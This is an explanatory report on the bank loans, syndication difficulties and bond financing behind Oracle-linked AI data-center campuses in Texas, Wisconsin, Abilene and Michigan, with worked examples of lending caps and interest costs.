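Under the Federal Reserve's rule, a banking group that invests in the debt of a special-purpose vehicle must also count an exposure to any company that has agreed to support the vehicle's credit, if that company's failure would cost the group money. Oracle's guarantee of up to $3.3 billion of one landlord's borrowing looks like such support, but it is less clear whether an ordinary lease counts. A national bank can use a credit default swap to reduce its legal exposure only if the swap covers the same legal entity that borrowed.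 A swap on Oracle would therefore protect the bank against much of the real risk of lending to the Wisconsin project company, but it would not free up any room under the legal limit.

### The banks' own caps

A bank can ignore these distinctions when it sets its own caps. Rudegeair and Jin, writing in the Hindustan Times, described caps that apply to a single counterparty "or tenant". If a cap covers tenants, every loan that relies on Oracle's rent counts toward it, whichever company is the borrower.

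Banks have good reason to set these caps well below the legal maximum. If JPMorgan lent $46.6 billion against one company and lost 40% of it, the $18.6 billion loss would equal about 6% of its common equity. JPMorgan would survive, as the legal limit is meant to ensure, but its shareholders would be unhappy. Supervisors also expect caution within the legal limit. In its letter about the delivery drivers, the OCC wrote that creating excessive concentrations is an unsafe practice, whether or not the lending limit applies.

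The largest banks seem to stay far below the legal maximum, which is 25% of tier 1 capital for most counterparties. Before the Federal Reserve completed its 2018 rule, it found very few exposures above 5% at the banking groups it planned to cover, according to *Single Counterparty Credit Limits*, a memo by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. If JPMorgan follows the same practice today, its cap on Oracle is probably below $16.1 billion, and may be much lower because Oracle's credit rating is weak for such a large borrower.

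*Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks*, The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, says data-center loans had grown so large that individual institutions were reaching their internal limits on risk concentration. No bank has said publicly how much it is willing to lend against Oracle. But JPMorgan had so much room under the legal limits that an internal cap, either its own or one at the banks it hoped to sell to, is a much more likely obstacle.

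Some caps cover a whole industry. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Crédit Agricole, a French bank, tried to sell about $19 million of a loan for a Hong Kong data center because it had reached its lending cap for data centers, according to The Business Times' *Hong Kong data centre loan sale shows banks limiting sector exposure*. The loan was unrelated to Oracle, and the amount was tiny for a bank of Crédit Agricole's size. A bank at its cap would have to refuse to finance an Oracle campus even if it had never lent against Oracle before. The same article reports that Voya Financial, an asset manager, is also limiting its holdings tied to large technology companies with long-term contracts for AI infrastructure.

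A bank that is close to its cap can sell loans, wait for borrowers to repay, or pay outside investors to bear part of the losses through a significant risk transfer. It can also raise the cap, since it set the cap itself. Lenders grew more comfortable with Oracle after it promised to raise about $50 billion, and some may have raised their caps.

### A worked example of a full limit

In this example, the loan sizes are real, but the number of banks, the equal shares and the caps are invented. Suppose the same 20 banks split every loan equally, and each has a $3 billion cap on Oracle. For a bank with $60 billion of tier 1 capital, $3 billion is 5%, the level that few exposures exceeded in 2018. The table shows how much each bank would hold after each loan if it took its full share, with 20 lenders and with 50.

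| Loan | Size | Running total per bank, 20 lenders | Running total per bank, 50 lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | $10 billion | $0.50 billion | $0.20 billion |
| Texas and Wisconsin | $38 billion | $2.40 billion | $0.96 billion |
| New Mexico | $18 billion | $3.30 billion | $1.32 billion |

With 20 lenders, the loans in the first two rows fit within each bank's limit. Each bank then has $600 million of room left, but its share of the New Mexico loan is $900 million. Together, the 20 banks can take only $12 billion of the $18 billion loan, which leaves the underwriting banks with $6 billion that nobody in the group can buy. The banks then can't lend to the Michigan campus or any other Oracle project, however good the terms.

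With 50 lenders, each bank holds $1.32 billion after all three rows and has $1.68 billion to spare, so the group could lend another $84 billion against Oracle. This helps explain why Vantage stressed that more than 50 lenders had taken part in its loans.

The 50-lender result is too optimistic, because the lenders who join later tend to be smaller. Suppose that 20 of the 50 have caps of $3 billion and the other 30 have caps of $500 million. Their combined capacity is then $75 billion rather than $150 billion. After $66 billion of loans, they have $9 billion left, less than the roughly $14 billion that the Michigan campus needed. Persuading the 20 large lenders to raise their caps to $4 billion would add $20 billion of capacity, more than the $15 billion that the 30 small lenders add.

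Banks can also lower their caps, which they commonly tie to a borrower's credit rating, and S&P cut Oracle's rating in July 2026. If the 20 banks in the original example had filled their $3 billion caps and then lowered them to $2 billion, each would be $1 billion over. They would not necessarily have to sell, but they couldn't lend more against Oracle until they had reduced their holdings. Any that wanted to sell would compete for buyers with the banks still trying to sell the last $6 billion of the New Mexico loan.

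## What happened when banks tried to sell the $38 billion of Texas and Wisconsin loans?

The banks found buyers for nearly all of the $38 billion, but they were still selling the last of it in April 2026, about eight months after JPMorgan Chase and the Japanese bank MUFG first committed money. Vantage, which is building both campuses, considers the sale a success, but people familiar with the sale told the Wall Street Journal that the banks had struggled. The accounts differ partly because Vantage wanted money for construction, while the banks wanted to get rid of most of the risk.

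### From commitment to launch

In August 2025, JPMorgan and MUFG first committed to underwrite $22 billion for Texas alone, to fund a planned campus of ten data centers on 1,200 acres in Shackelford County, according to National Technology News' *JPMorgan and MUFG back $22bn financing for Vantage Data Centers*. The investment firms Silver Lake and DigitalBridge committed another $3 billion of equity, bringing the budget to $25 billion. Capital Brief's *JP Morgan and MUFG to lead US$22b data centre financing deal* reports that the banks had not yet priced the loan, so they apparently took on the risk before they knew what interest rate other lenders would want.

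By September 4 the Texas loan had grown to $23 billion and several banks had committed to it. A second loan, for Port Washington, Wisconsin, brought the package to roughly $38 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Banks Ready $38 Billion of Debt for Oracle-Tied Data Centers* (2025). Lenders were eager, and banks were competing with private credit firms, which lend investors' money directly to companies, to underwrite large data centers. In October, bonds for a Meta data center in Louisiana rose by as much as 10 cents on the dollar soon after they started trading, and the asset manager Pimco made a paper profit of about $2 billion.

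*Record US$38b debt sale nears for Oracle-tied data centres* (Amodeo, Bloomberg, October 24, 2025) reports that Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs, BNP Paribas, Société Générale and SMBC took portions of the debt in a first round. Other banks and some institutional investors took more in a second round, which closed that week. The banks were preparing to launch the full offering as soon as the following Monday, October 27.

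They may have missed that date. In November an investor told Octus that JPMorgan and the other banks were still collecting orders from funds and that the launch was a few weeks away. The two reports could also describe different stages of the sale, since the banks may have approached other banks first and funds later. Either way, the sale continued into the winter, when lenders had new reasons to be careful. Oracle disclosed $248 billion of future lease payments in December, and the cost of insuring its debt was climbing.

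Vantage started building in Wisconsin before the sale finished. It broke ground on December 17 on four buildings with up to 902 megawatts of capacity, due for completion in 2028, according to Construction Owners' *$15B Vantage Data Center Breaks Ground in Port Washington* (2025).

Business Insider was the first to report trouble, in January 2026. In the passages that appear in Briefly's *Oracle and OpenAI's data center buildout requires billions in debt*, a person familiar with the situation said that JPMorgan was finding less interest as it sold pieces of the debt. The person said that both projects were fully financed and that the slowdown had not alarmed the bankers, because it came at the end of such a large offering. But the person acknowledged that banks and investors had grown wary in recent months of taking on too much exposure to Oracle.

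### What the lenders were buying

The package consists of two loans, $23.25 billion for Shackelford County and $14.75 billion for Port Washington. Each runs for four years and can be extended twice, by a year each time. Vantage draws the money in stages and pays 2.5 percentage points over SOFR, a benchmark rate that tracks the cost of borrowing overnight against US government bonds. SOFR was a little over 4% in late October 2025, so lenders could initially expect to earn between 6.5% and 7% on the money drawn. Once Vantage had drawn both loans in full, the margin over SOFR alone would come to $950 million a year.

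Oracle's own bonds due in 2030 yielded 4.62% on November 10, according to Octus. A lender to Vantage would earn well over a percentage point more than a bondholder for relying on the same company, though the comparison is rough because the loan's rate moves with SOFR and the bond's is fixed. The extra interest compensates lenders for financing buildings that did not exist yet, holding loans that are much harder to resell than bonds, and having a weaker claim on Oracle if it went bankrupt.

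Amodeo reports that Vantage pays only interest during construction and starts to repay the debt once a site is operating. That leaves little time to repay the loans before they fall due. The Port Washington campus should be complete in 2028, and its loan would mature in late 2029 or the first half of 2030 without an extension. If Vantage repaid it on a 17-year schedule at 6.5% interest, the first year's payment would reduce the $14.75 billion debt by about $500 million, and Vantage would have to refinance the rest.

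The investors' equity would absorb only a modest loss before the lenders had to bear some of it. In the August plan for Texas, equity covered 12% of the budget. The loan has since grown by $1.25 billion, so if equity stayed at $3 billion, it now covers a little over 11%. The published figures for Wisconsin look worse, because a $14.75 billion loan would cover 98% of a $15 billion campus. Banks are unlikely to have agreed to that, so the $15 billion probably excludes some costs the loan covers, such as interest during construction.

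### What a 1% fee is worth

Late in the sale, the banks reportedly added an upfront fee of 1% for smaller investors. An investor that committed $10 million would receive $100,000 at the start, plus a margin of $250,000 a year once Vantage had drawn the money.

Lenders usually divide such a fee by the life of the loan to find what it adds to the yearly return. Over four years, a 1% fee adds 0.25 percentage points a year, which lifts the margin from 2.5 points to 2.75. The true gain is slightly larger, about 0.29 points at an interest rate of 6.5%, because the investor gets the fee at the start. The simple calculation would give 0.17 points if Vantage used both extensions and kept the loan for six years, or 0.40 if it refinanced after two and a half years.

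The fee is worth more when the loan is drawn in stages, assuming the investor receives it on the whole commitment. If Vantage had drawn half of the money on average over four years, the $100,000 would be earned on $5 million and would add half a percentage point a year to the investor's return. But the investor has to keep the other $5 million available, usually for a small commitment fee.

By any of these measures the fee is small. If investors had thought the loans badly underpriced, an extra quarter or even half a point would not have persuaded many of them. The fee was more likely meant to attract lenders who had not yet considered the deal. A small lender that had never lent against Oracle had its whole limit free and needed only a reason to evaluate the loans. The fee also cost the sellers little, at $10 million for every $1 billion they sold this way.

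### Conflicting accounts of the sale

| Account | Buyers | How the sale went |
|---|---|---|
| Business Insider's source, January 2026 | banks and institutional investors | successful overall, with less interest near the end |
| Bloomberg, on the sale as of April 2026 | more than 20 banks and other investors | under $1 billion still for sale; some banks holding more than planned |
| Wall Street Journal, April 2026 | many of the usual buyers at their limit for Oracle | months of struggle |
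| Vantage, April 2026 | more than 50 lenders | largely complete by the end of 2025; all underwriting banks successful |
| Financial Times, May 2026 | non-bank buyers approached | months of effort; some banks offering a discount |

Bloomberg's count of "more than 20" buyers is compatible with Vantage's count of 50, particularly if Bloomberg counted only banks and Vantage counted every lender. Vantage may also have counted a lender twice if it joined both loans, or counted several funds under one manager separately. The average stake in the $38 billion would be $1.9 billion with 20 lenders and $760 million with 50. The actual stakes are surely unequal, with the underwriting banks holding far more than the lenders that joined later.

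Vantage's timing also fits Bloomberg's. If less than $1 billion remained for sale in April, buyers or the banks themselves had taken up more than 97% of the debt by then. Vantage said only that the loans were "largely" syndicated in the last quarter of 2025. That would be true if the banks had placed, say, 85% by New Year, leaving $5.7 billion to sell as investors lost interest. The trouble in early 2026 that Rudegeair and Jin reported in the Hindustan Times would then have concerned that remaining debt.

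Vantage said that all the underwriting banks reached "successful syndication levels", but Bloomberg reported that some of them held more than they had planned. Vantage may have been using the phrase in a technical sense. Underwriting agreements often define a syndication as successful once a bank's share has fallen to an agreed amount, after which the bank can no longer demand better terms from the borrower. A bank could reach that amount and still hold more than its own risk managers wanted, so both statements could be true. If Vantage meant that every bank had sold as much as it hoped to, then either Vantage or Bloomberg is wrong, and Bloomberg's version fits better with the other reporting. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times named SMBC, one of the first-round underwriters, among the banks looking for ways to shed data-center risk.

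Bloomberg's figure of under $1 billion covers only the debt the banks were still trying to sell, not what they had given up on selling and decided to keep. If each of the seven banks Amodeo named had kept $500 million more than planned (an invented figure), the figure would leave out $3.5 billion of unwanted debt. Taken together, Bloomberg's two findings mean the sale probably fell short by more than $1 billion, though nobody has published the banks' holdings.

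Every piece of the loans that JPMorgan sold to another bank used up an equal amount of room under the buyer's limit. The loans could therefore have constrained later Oracle projects even if every underwriting bank had sold as much as it intended.

It is fair to say that the banks struggled to sell the loans, because the sale took months longer than they wanted and left some of them with too much of the debt. But no outlet has reported that the campuses ran short of money or that the banks were stuck with most of the $38 billion.

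It is unclear how far these accounts confirm one another, because most of the sources are anonymous and several may be the same people. Business Insider's source sounds like someone close to the banks, and the favorable parts of that account could be meant to help sell the loans. The admission that investors had become wary of Oracle is more persuasive because it didn't help the sellers. Vantage spoke on the record, but it will have to borrow from these lenders again and so has good reason to describe them as satisfied.

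Business Insider quoted two people by name, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Trump’s Huge AI Project Is Running Into a Major Financial Problem*. One was Dhaval Shah, a director at S&P Global's infrastructure ratings business, who had heard from market participants that some banks might be nearing the limit of the exposure they were comfortable with on certain data-center projects. His remark supports the explanation the Journal published three months later, although it was secondhand and did not mention Oracle.

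Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson said he was "very surprised" that banks had underwritten the loans, and that the market had shown they were not investment-grade debt. The interest rate gives his view some support. Octus reports that in November 2025, Vantage's loans would have paid about 6.5%, close to the 6.73% yield on junk-rated data-center bonds from TeraWulf, a Bitcoin mining company that had a guarantee from Google. But Vantage's banks had settled on their rate in October, before demand weakened, so it mostly reflects what they charge for lending on unfinished buildings. The slow sales are also poor evidence of bad credit, because many of the buyers can't take on more of this debt. If investors had considered the loans junk, the banks would probably have needed to offer much more than a 1% fee to sell the rest.

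### The discounted offers

The Financial Times reported that some banks had tried to sell the loans at a discount to non-bank buyers. wallstreet-online's *ING soll Käufer für 500 Millionen KI-Kredite suchen* dates a Financial Times report on banks shedding data-center risk to May 3, 2026, shortly after Vantage declared the sale a success. The Decoder's summary doesn't give the size of the discount or indicate that a sale went through.

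Selling at 99 cents on the dollar costs a bank the same as paying the buyer a 1% fee, so the reported fee and the reported discounts could be two descriptions of the same offer. Deeper discounts are common, however, when a bank sells a construction loan before the project is complete. The Straits Times' *HSBC offloads US$300m in troubled data centre loan at steep discount*, a Bloomberg report from November 2026 about the New Mexico campus, says that these banks often have to accept a discount larger than the upfront fees they received.

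Non-bank buyers are likely to ask for such a discount because they usually want a higher return than banks do. For example, a credit fund that needs to earn 8% a year can offer about 95 cents on the dollar for a fully drawn loan that pays 6.5% interest, with the principal due in four years. A bank selling $500 million at that price would lose $25 million, more than the $10 million it would have earned from a 2% fee. Many banks would rather keep a loan they expect Vantage to repay in full.

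A bank might still sell if it had a better use for the lending capacity. Hank Calenti, a strategist at SMBC, said that how many more data-center loans banks sell in general will depend on how the discount compares with the benefit of freeing up funds for new lending, according to UA.News' *ING reportedly seeks buyers for $500 mln in data center loans*. In the example, the bank would have to expect more than $25 million from using the freed capacity. That might be worth it for a bank that is at its limit for Oracle and has another large Oracle fee in prospect, but not for one with no such plans.

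Some lenders may have had to keep their loans. According to The Straits Times, banks in construction loans sometimes have to wait for a "pooled sell-down agreement" to expire before they can sell. Under these agreements, the underwriting banks generally sell together so that none can undercut the others. It is not known whether the Vantage loans had one. If they did, that would help explain why discounted offers surfaced only towards the end.

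### Did the loans close?

In April 2026, Vantage expected both loans to close by the end of June. Neither Vantage nor the banks appear to have announced since then that the loans closed.

"Close" can mean either the signing that lets the developer start drawing money or the end of the syndication, when the last buyers formally become lenders and the underwriting banks' shares shrink to match. Vantage probably meant the second, because Business Insider's source had described both projects as fully financed in January and Vantage was already building.

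Progress at the sites also suggests that Vantage is drawing on the loans. *Another data center tops out*, an article in Port Washington's local newspaper, the Ozaukee Press, puts the Wisconsin campus at 12% to 15% complete, with steelwork under way on its fourth and last data center. In Texas, the Shackelford County campus was waiting for its first servers by November 2026. Developers often have to spend their equity before they can draw on a loan, so neither fact proves that Vantage has drawn much of the debt. But equity alone could not have funded construction for long at two campuses with a combined budget of about $40 billion.

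No price for either loan has become public. By contrast, banks were quoting the New Mexico loan at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar in September 2026, according to CNA's *Oracle's $18 billion data center debt under pressure, FT reports*. The lack of quotes for the Texas and Wisconsin loans could mean that the lenders are content with them, or that they do not want to find out how much the loans would sell for.

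In November 2026, the Dutch bank ING sought bids for about $500 million of loans to a dozen data centers. Reuters' *ING puts $500 million of data-center loans up for sale*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says that the portfolio included debt linked to Vantage but does not name the campuses, and Vantage has many besides those financed by the $38 billion of loans. Ehsan (2026), in *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million*, says that most of the pool had no connection to Stargate, and describes a $25 million piece of the New Mexico loan as the first Stargate-linked debt to face an open test of its price. If that is right, ING was not selling any of the Texas or Wisconsin loans.

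## Why was the Abilene expansion leased to Microsoft?

Crusoe leased the Abilene expansion to Microsoft because first OpenAI and then Oracle gave it up. OpenAI seems to have left mainly because the site would not have power soon enough. Oracle then tried to keep the site for another customer but failed. The best explanation is that lenders were reluctant to finance the site with Oracle as the tenant, though this account relies on unnamed sources.

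### Two sites side by side

The original campus has eight buildings, which Oracle leases from Crusoe and fills with servers for OpenAI. Sacra reports that JPMorgan provided $9.6 billion of debt for the campus, that Crusoe and Blue Owl put in $5 billion of equity, and that the lease runs for 15 years. The dispute over the expansion did not affect the lease.

Crusoe was still clearing the neighboring land for the expansion when Microsoft leased it, although The Decoder's *Microsoft snaps up Texas data center that Oracle and OpenAI left behind* describes it as "originally built" for Oracle and OpenAI.

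Published sizes for the expansion range from 600 to 900 megawatts, partly because the plan changed. OpenAI announced a possible 600 megawatts in September 2025. A Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2026) says the companies discussed enlarging the whole complex from 1.2 to about 2.0 gigawatts, which would add about 800 megawatts. Oracle wanted OpenAI to take six more buildings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Oracle stop expanding their flagship data center in Texas*.

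Crusoe is building two much larger buildings for Microsoft, each with 336 megawatts for computing equipment (Crusoe, 2026). Together they provide 672 megawatts, close to the 700 that Bloomberg reported. The 900 megawatts in Crusoe's announcement is the capacity of the site's power plant. The plant will be more than twice the size of the 350-megawatt gas plant at the original campus, according to O'Brien (2026), in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*.

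### How the talks ended

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI begin talks about expanding |
| September 23, 2025 | OpenAI announces a possible 600-megawatt expansion |
| About February 2026 | OpenAI declines the extra space |
| About March 1, 2026 | Oracle drops a plan to take the site for a different AI customer |
| March 6, 2026 | Bloomberg reports that Oracle and OpenAI have abandoned the expansion |
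| March 24, 2026 | Bloomberg reports that Microsoft has agreed to rent the site |
| March 27, 2026 | Crusoe announces the Microsoft project |

The dates of the two withdrawals are approximate. Anissa Gardizy of The Information wrote on March 9 that OpenAI had declined "several weeks ago" and that Oracle had decided against going ahead "last weekend". Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) had already reported both withdrawals on March 6, so Gardizy probably meant the weekend of February 28.

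Other companies showed interest before Microsoft did. According to Insurance Journal's sources, Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit and helped bring in Meta as a possible tenant because it wanted its chips in the buildings rather than those of its rival AMD. The talks with Meta were still going on in early March.

Sachin Katti, who runs OpenAI's computing infrastructure, gave the clearest public account. He wrote that the company had considered expanding at Abilene but "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations."

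Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect" in a post on X on March 9. According to Capacity's *Oracle denies it’s abandoned Texas AI data centre expansion* (2026), Oracle said that two buildings were fully operational, that the rest of the campus was on track, and that it had finished leasing the 4.5 gigawatts it had promised OpenAI. In a second post the next day, Oracle denied that the planned capacity at Abilene was late.

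The Tom's Hardware article *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* points out that neither post addressed the expansion lease. Oracle mostly rebutted claims that Bloomberg had not made, since Bloomberg's article also described the 4.5-gigawatt agreement as on track. Tom's Hardware suggests that Oracle replied so forcefully because shareholders were already suing it over its disclosures about the build-out.

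Oracle declined to comment when Bloomberg reported Microsoft's lease, according to Babu of Reuters. In Crusoe's announcement, Noelle Walsh, Microsoft's head of cloud operations, said Microsoft wanted reliable infrastructure at scale as demand for AI grew. The announcement does not cover the earlier talks with Oracle and OpenAI or how Crusoe would pay for the buildings.

### Did OpenAI simply want to be elsewhere?

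OpenAI's change of plan is the best-supported explanation, because a named executive confirmed it and the March reports match his account. It is less clear why OpenAI preferred other sites. Bloomberg's sources said OpenAI complicated the talks by often changing its forecasts of how much computing it would need. The Decoder gives power as the reason, reporting that the extra supply was at least a year away and that OpenAI planned to install Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips at a different data center. According to Tom's Hardware, The Information also called the wait for power the "real reason" OpenAI left.

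Crusoe's schedule supports the claim about power. The company expects to have power at the first Microsoft building in mid-2027, more than a year after OpenAI turned the site down. Nvidia was due to start shipping Rubin chips in the second half of 2026, so OpenAI would have needed another site for the first of them.

Tom's Hardware goes further and argues that OpenAI would have been paying for Blackwell chips, the generation before Rubin, at a site that opened after Rubin was on sale. This is less convincing, because OpenAI could have waited and put Rubin chips in the expansion. A building can outlast several generations of hardware, as Oracle said of its data centers in its second post, quoted in Stocktwits' *Oracle Says Flagship Data Center Expansion On Track*.

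The wait for power also does not explain why Oracle left. If Gardizy's source is right, Oracle still wanted the site after OpenAI turned it down, and by then Oracle presumably knew how long the power would take. Microsoft accepted the same wait, even though its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said he expected a glut of computing capacity and falling prices by 2027 or 2028.

Bloomberg also reported that winter weather had damaged cooling equipment at the original campus and shut down buildings for days, which strained relations between Oracle and Crusoe. Both companies said their relationship was strong. Bloomberg did not give the outage as a reason the talks failed, though it could have made Oracle less keen to rent more space from Crusoe.

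### Did lenders refuse Oracle?

The claim that lenders "balked" at Oracle as the tenant comes from unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal's April article, which the Hindustan Times also carried. Benzinga repeated the claim but added no evidence. Bloomberg's March report gives it some independent support, since its sources said financing had complicated the talks. But the Journal and Bloomberg may have spoken to some of the same people, and "financing" could mean many things, including how much equity Crusoe had to provide.

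The circumstances fit the Journal's account. Banks were still trying to sell the last of the Vantage loans that winter, and many lenders were near their caps for Oracle. Crusoe then found a new tenant for the same land, with the same wait for power, within about a month of Oracle's withdrawal. That suggests the obstacle had more to do with Oracle than with the site. Another possible explanation is that Oracle's other customer backed out, in which case Oracle would have had no reason to sign a lease even if lenders had been willing to finance it.

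"Balked" is also vague. The lenders could have refused outright, or asked for a higher interest rate or more equity than Crusoe and Oracle would accept. The Journal did not say how many lenders were involved or when they objected.

These explanations can all be true. OpenAI may have declined in February because of the power supply and its own changing forecasts, and Oracle may then have looked for another customer but failed to get the site financed. The financing problems may also have delayed the power supply. The talks dragged on for more than six months, partly over financing, and Crusoe could presumably have started on the power supply sooner if Oracle had signed in the fall of 2025.

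The accounts disagree only about which cause was decisive. The Journal reports that the lenders' reluctance led Crusoe to lease to Microsoft, and does not mention that OpenAI had already turned the space down. Katti describes the decision as OpenAI's free choice and does not mention money. The Journal's explanation is more plausible for Oracle's exit than for OpenAI's.

### Why would a lender care who the tenant is?

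Crusoe's lenders would rely on the tenant's rent, so a loan for the same building is safer with a more creditworthy tenant. Oracle's BBB rating from S&P was eight steps below Microsoft's, which has been AAA since 2008. Fortune (2025) noted that Oracle was the only one of five large technology borrowers rated in the BBB range, and that the other four could all generate large free cash flow.

Credit default swaps showed a similar gap. In late March, the week Microsoft's lease became public, a five-year swap on Oracle traded at 198.58 basis points, according to GMT8 Press (2026). A close at that level would have broken the record from December 2008. Finviz put the price for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at about 45 basis points, and found that Microsoft's price had also been steady over the previous year. In April, The Motley Fool's *Alphabet vs. Oracle* concluded from swap prices that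 investors were not particularly worried about Microsoft defaulting.

Finviz lists yields of 5.10% for Oracle and 3.75% for Microsoft on bonds due in September 2030, a difference of 1.35 percentage points. Suppose Crusoe borrowed $10 billion and lenders wanted 6.5% interest with Oracle as the tenant. If the whole difference in bond yields carried over to the loan, they would accept 5.15% with Microsoft as the tenant. The table uses the same 17-year repayment period and 1.25 ratio of rent to installment as the earlier example of a project company.

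| Yearly cost on a $10 billion loan | Oracle as tenant (6.5%) | Microsoft as tenant (5.15%) |
|---|---|---|
| Interest during construction, once fully drawn | $650 million | $515 million |
| Installment after construction | $989 million | $897 million |
| Rent the lenders would require | $1.24 billion | $1.12 billion |

Microsoft could rent the same building for about $115 million a year less than Oracle, or Crusoe could charge the same rent and give its investors $92 million more. The real difference would probably be smaller, because some of the interest on a construction loan compensates lenders for risks unrelated to the tenant, such as cost overruns.

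An extra $115 million a year would add only about 10% to the rent, and Oracle might well have paid that for a site it wanted. If lenders did stop the deal, their caps on lending to Oracle are a more likely reason than the interest rate. According to Sacra's figures, JPMorgan alone had already provided a large amount of financing next door that depended on Oracle's rent. Financing based on a Microsoft lease would count toward the cap on Microsoft instead.

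Leasing to Microsoft instead of Oracle still leaves some exposure to OpenAI, which accounts for 45% of Microsoft's backlog, according to The Motley Fool. But Microsoft could still pay the rent on two buildings if OpenAI ran into trouble.

### What Oracle and OpenAI lost

Oracle and OpenAI kept the 1.2 gigawatts they had already contracted for, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's agreements with Oracle had not changed. Reuters' sources, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026), said other campuses would supply the expansion's 600 megawatts instead. Oracle said it had finished leasing the capacity for the 4.5-gigawatt contract, so on paper the contract did not need the expansion, but developers still had to finish many of the leased buildings.

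They gave up the chance to add 600 to 800 megawatts beside a working campus from mid-2027. The lower figure is about 13% of the 4.5-gigawatt contract. This may not have set OpenAI back much, since it had more than half a dozen other American sites under development, though some, such as the Wisconsin campus, will take longer.

Oracle may have lost more than OpenAI, because it also gave up whatever business the other AI customer would have brought. The site went to Microsoft, one of Oracle's main rivals in cloud computing. In October 2026, TechRadar's *Massive 1.5 million sq ft data center campus planned for West Texas* still listed Microsoft as the expected tenant.

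Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings at the original campus by September 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers. Epoch AI estimated from the pace of construction that the last two would be ready in early November. Sacra had expected the whole campus to be running by mid-2026, while Crusoe said in March that it would be running by the end of the year.

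## Who financed the Michigan campus, and how else do banks pass on the risk?

Related Digital paid for the Michigan campus mostly with a $14 billion bond, and funds run by Pimco, a large American bond manager, bought about $10 billion of it. Crusoe got around lenders' reluctance at Abilene by finding a different tenant, while Related Digital kept Oracle as its tenant and turned to bond investors. Banks that already hold data-center loans can also keep them and pay investors to cover part of any losses, and several of Oracle's lenders have explored this.

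### From Blue Owl to Pimco

OpenAI announced the campus on October 30, 2025, and Related Digital needed six months to finance it. The plan was for three single-story buildings with 1,383 megawatts, according to CBS News' *$16 billion data center campus in Saline Township secures financing, construction underway*. Blue Owl, an investor in the Abilene campus, held advanced talks about funding the project but withdrew when it could not agree on terms, the Financial Times reported on December 17. Oracle's shares fell more than 4% that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Oracle spooks the stock market* (2025).

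The Financial Times reported that lenders had asked for "stricter leasing and debt terms" as opinion shifted on AI spending and Oracle's debts grew (quoted in Wang, *Funding stalls for Oracle’s Michigan datacenter as Blue Owl bows out*, 2025). Oracle replied that Related Digital had chosen "the best equity partner from a competitive group of options" and that talks were on schedule (Bloomberg, *Oracle Says Blue Owl Not in Michigan Deal, Talks on Track*, 2025).

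Both accounts could be true, since a developer with several bidders would probably drop one whose lenders demanded more. But there may not have been many bidders. Bloomberg's *Blackstone Weighs Bigger Role for Oracle’s Michigan Data Center* (2026) reported in late January that other investors had balked at the risks. Blackstone, the investment firm in talks to provide equity, was also considering lending to the project. Bisnow's *Related, Oracle Finalizing $16B Data Center Financing Deal* says the long negotiations put the development's future in doubt.

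Bank of America, chosen partly for its smaller exposure to Oracle, led the search for debt. Oracle was reportedly willing to tighten its lease, which would usually mean giving up some of its rights to delay, reduce or stop rent payments.

By April 7, 2026, Pimco was in talks with Bank of America about the whole $14 billion of debt and might pass some of it on to others, according to Bloomberg's *Pimco Said to Weigh $14 Billion Debt Deal for Oracle Data Center* (2026). The banks priced the bond on April 24. That day, the Financial Times reported that investors were pushing for a higher yield because of Oracle's debts and the recent surge in AI borrowing, according to Newsquawk's *Investors reportedly pushing for a higher yield* (2026).

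Related Digital (2026) announced the financing that evening. Pimco bought about $10 billion of the bond, other investors bought the rest, and Blackstone put in about $2 billion of equity, according to CNA's *Related Digital secures financing for $16 billion Oracle data center in Michigan*, which cites Bloomberg. Pimco declined to comment, but its law firm, Greenberg Traurig (2026), confirmed that Pimco's funds were the biggest buyer. The deal closed on April 30, according to Gibson Dunn (2026), which advised Related Digital.

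The equity covers about 12.5% of the $16 billion budget, close to the share planned for Vantage's Texas campus. The debt was very large even for this industry, since the average American data-center loan in 2025 was $1.2 billion and the median was only $40 million (S&P Global, 2026).

### What the bond costs

The borrower is a project company, RD Michigan Property Owner I LLC, and the bond pays 7.5% a year until 2045, according to Paul Hastings (2026), the law firm for the banks that sold it. The Next Web's *Oracle needed the world’s biggest bond fund* gives the term as 19.5 years, with six years of interest-only payments and then 13 years of repayment. The two periods add up to 19 years, so one of the figures is probably rounded.

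Interest is $1.05 billion a year for the first six years, or $6.3 billion. If the project company then repays the debt in 13 equal yearly installments, each is $1.72 billion by the formula used earlier. The installments total $22.4 billion, including $8.4 billion of interest, which brings total interest to about $14.7 billion, slightly more than the amount borrowed. Total interest would be about $13.7 billion if the company repaid the same amount of principal each year, because the debt would shrink faster at the start.

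Bondholders will receive no principal until about 2032. OpenAI's payments to Oracle start in 2027 under a five-year contract, so it could end just as repayment begins, when the yearly payment would rise by 64%. Pimco and the other buyers are relying heavily on Oracle's promise to pay rent after that date, whether or not OpenAI renews.

The table compares the bond with the two Vantage loans.

| | Vantage loans (Texas and Wisconsin) | Michigan bond |
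|---|---|---|
| Amount | $38 billion | $14 billion |
| Interest | floating, about 6.5% to 7% in late 2025 | fixed at 7.5% |
| Term | four years, or up to six with extensions | 19.5 years |
| How most of it gets repaid | new long-term debt | installments over the last 13 years |
| Main holders | banks | funds and accounts managed by Pimco |

Related Digital pays a higher rate than Vantage, but it doesn't have to raise $14 billion of new debt around 2030, when investors may be even warier of Oracle. It also knows what its interest will be until 2045.

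A bond is an awkward way to pay for construction, however, because the borrower normally receives all the money at once and pays interest on it before spending it. If construction took two years and spending were even, Related Digital would pay $2.1 billion of interest, compared with about $1.05 billion on a loan at the same rate drawn in stages. Earning 4% on the unspent cash would recover about $560 million of the difference, leaving a net cost of nearly $500 million.

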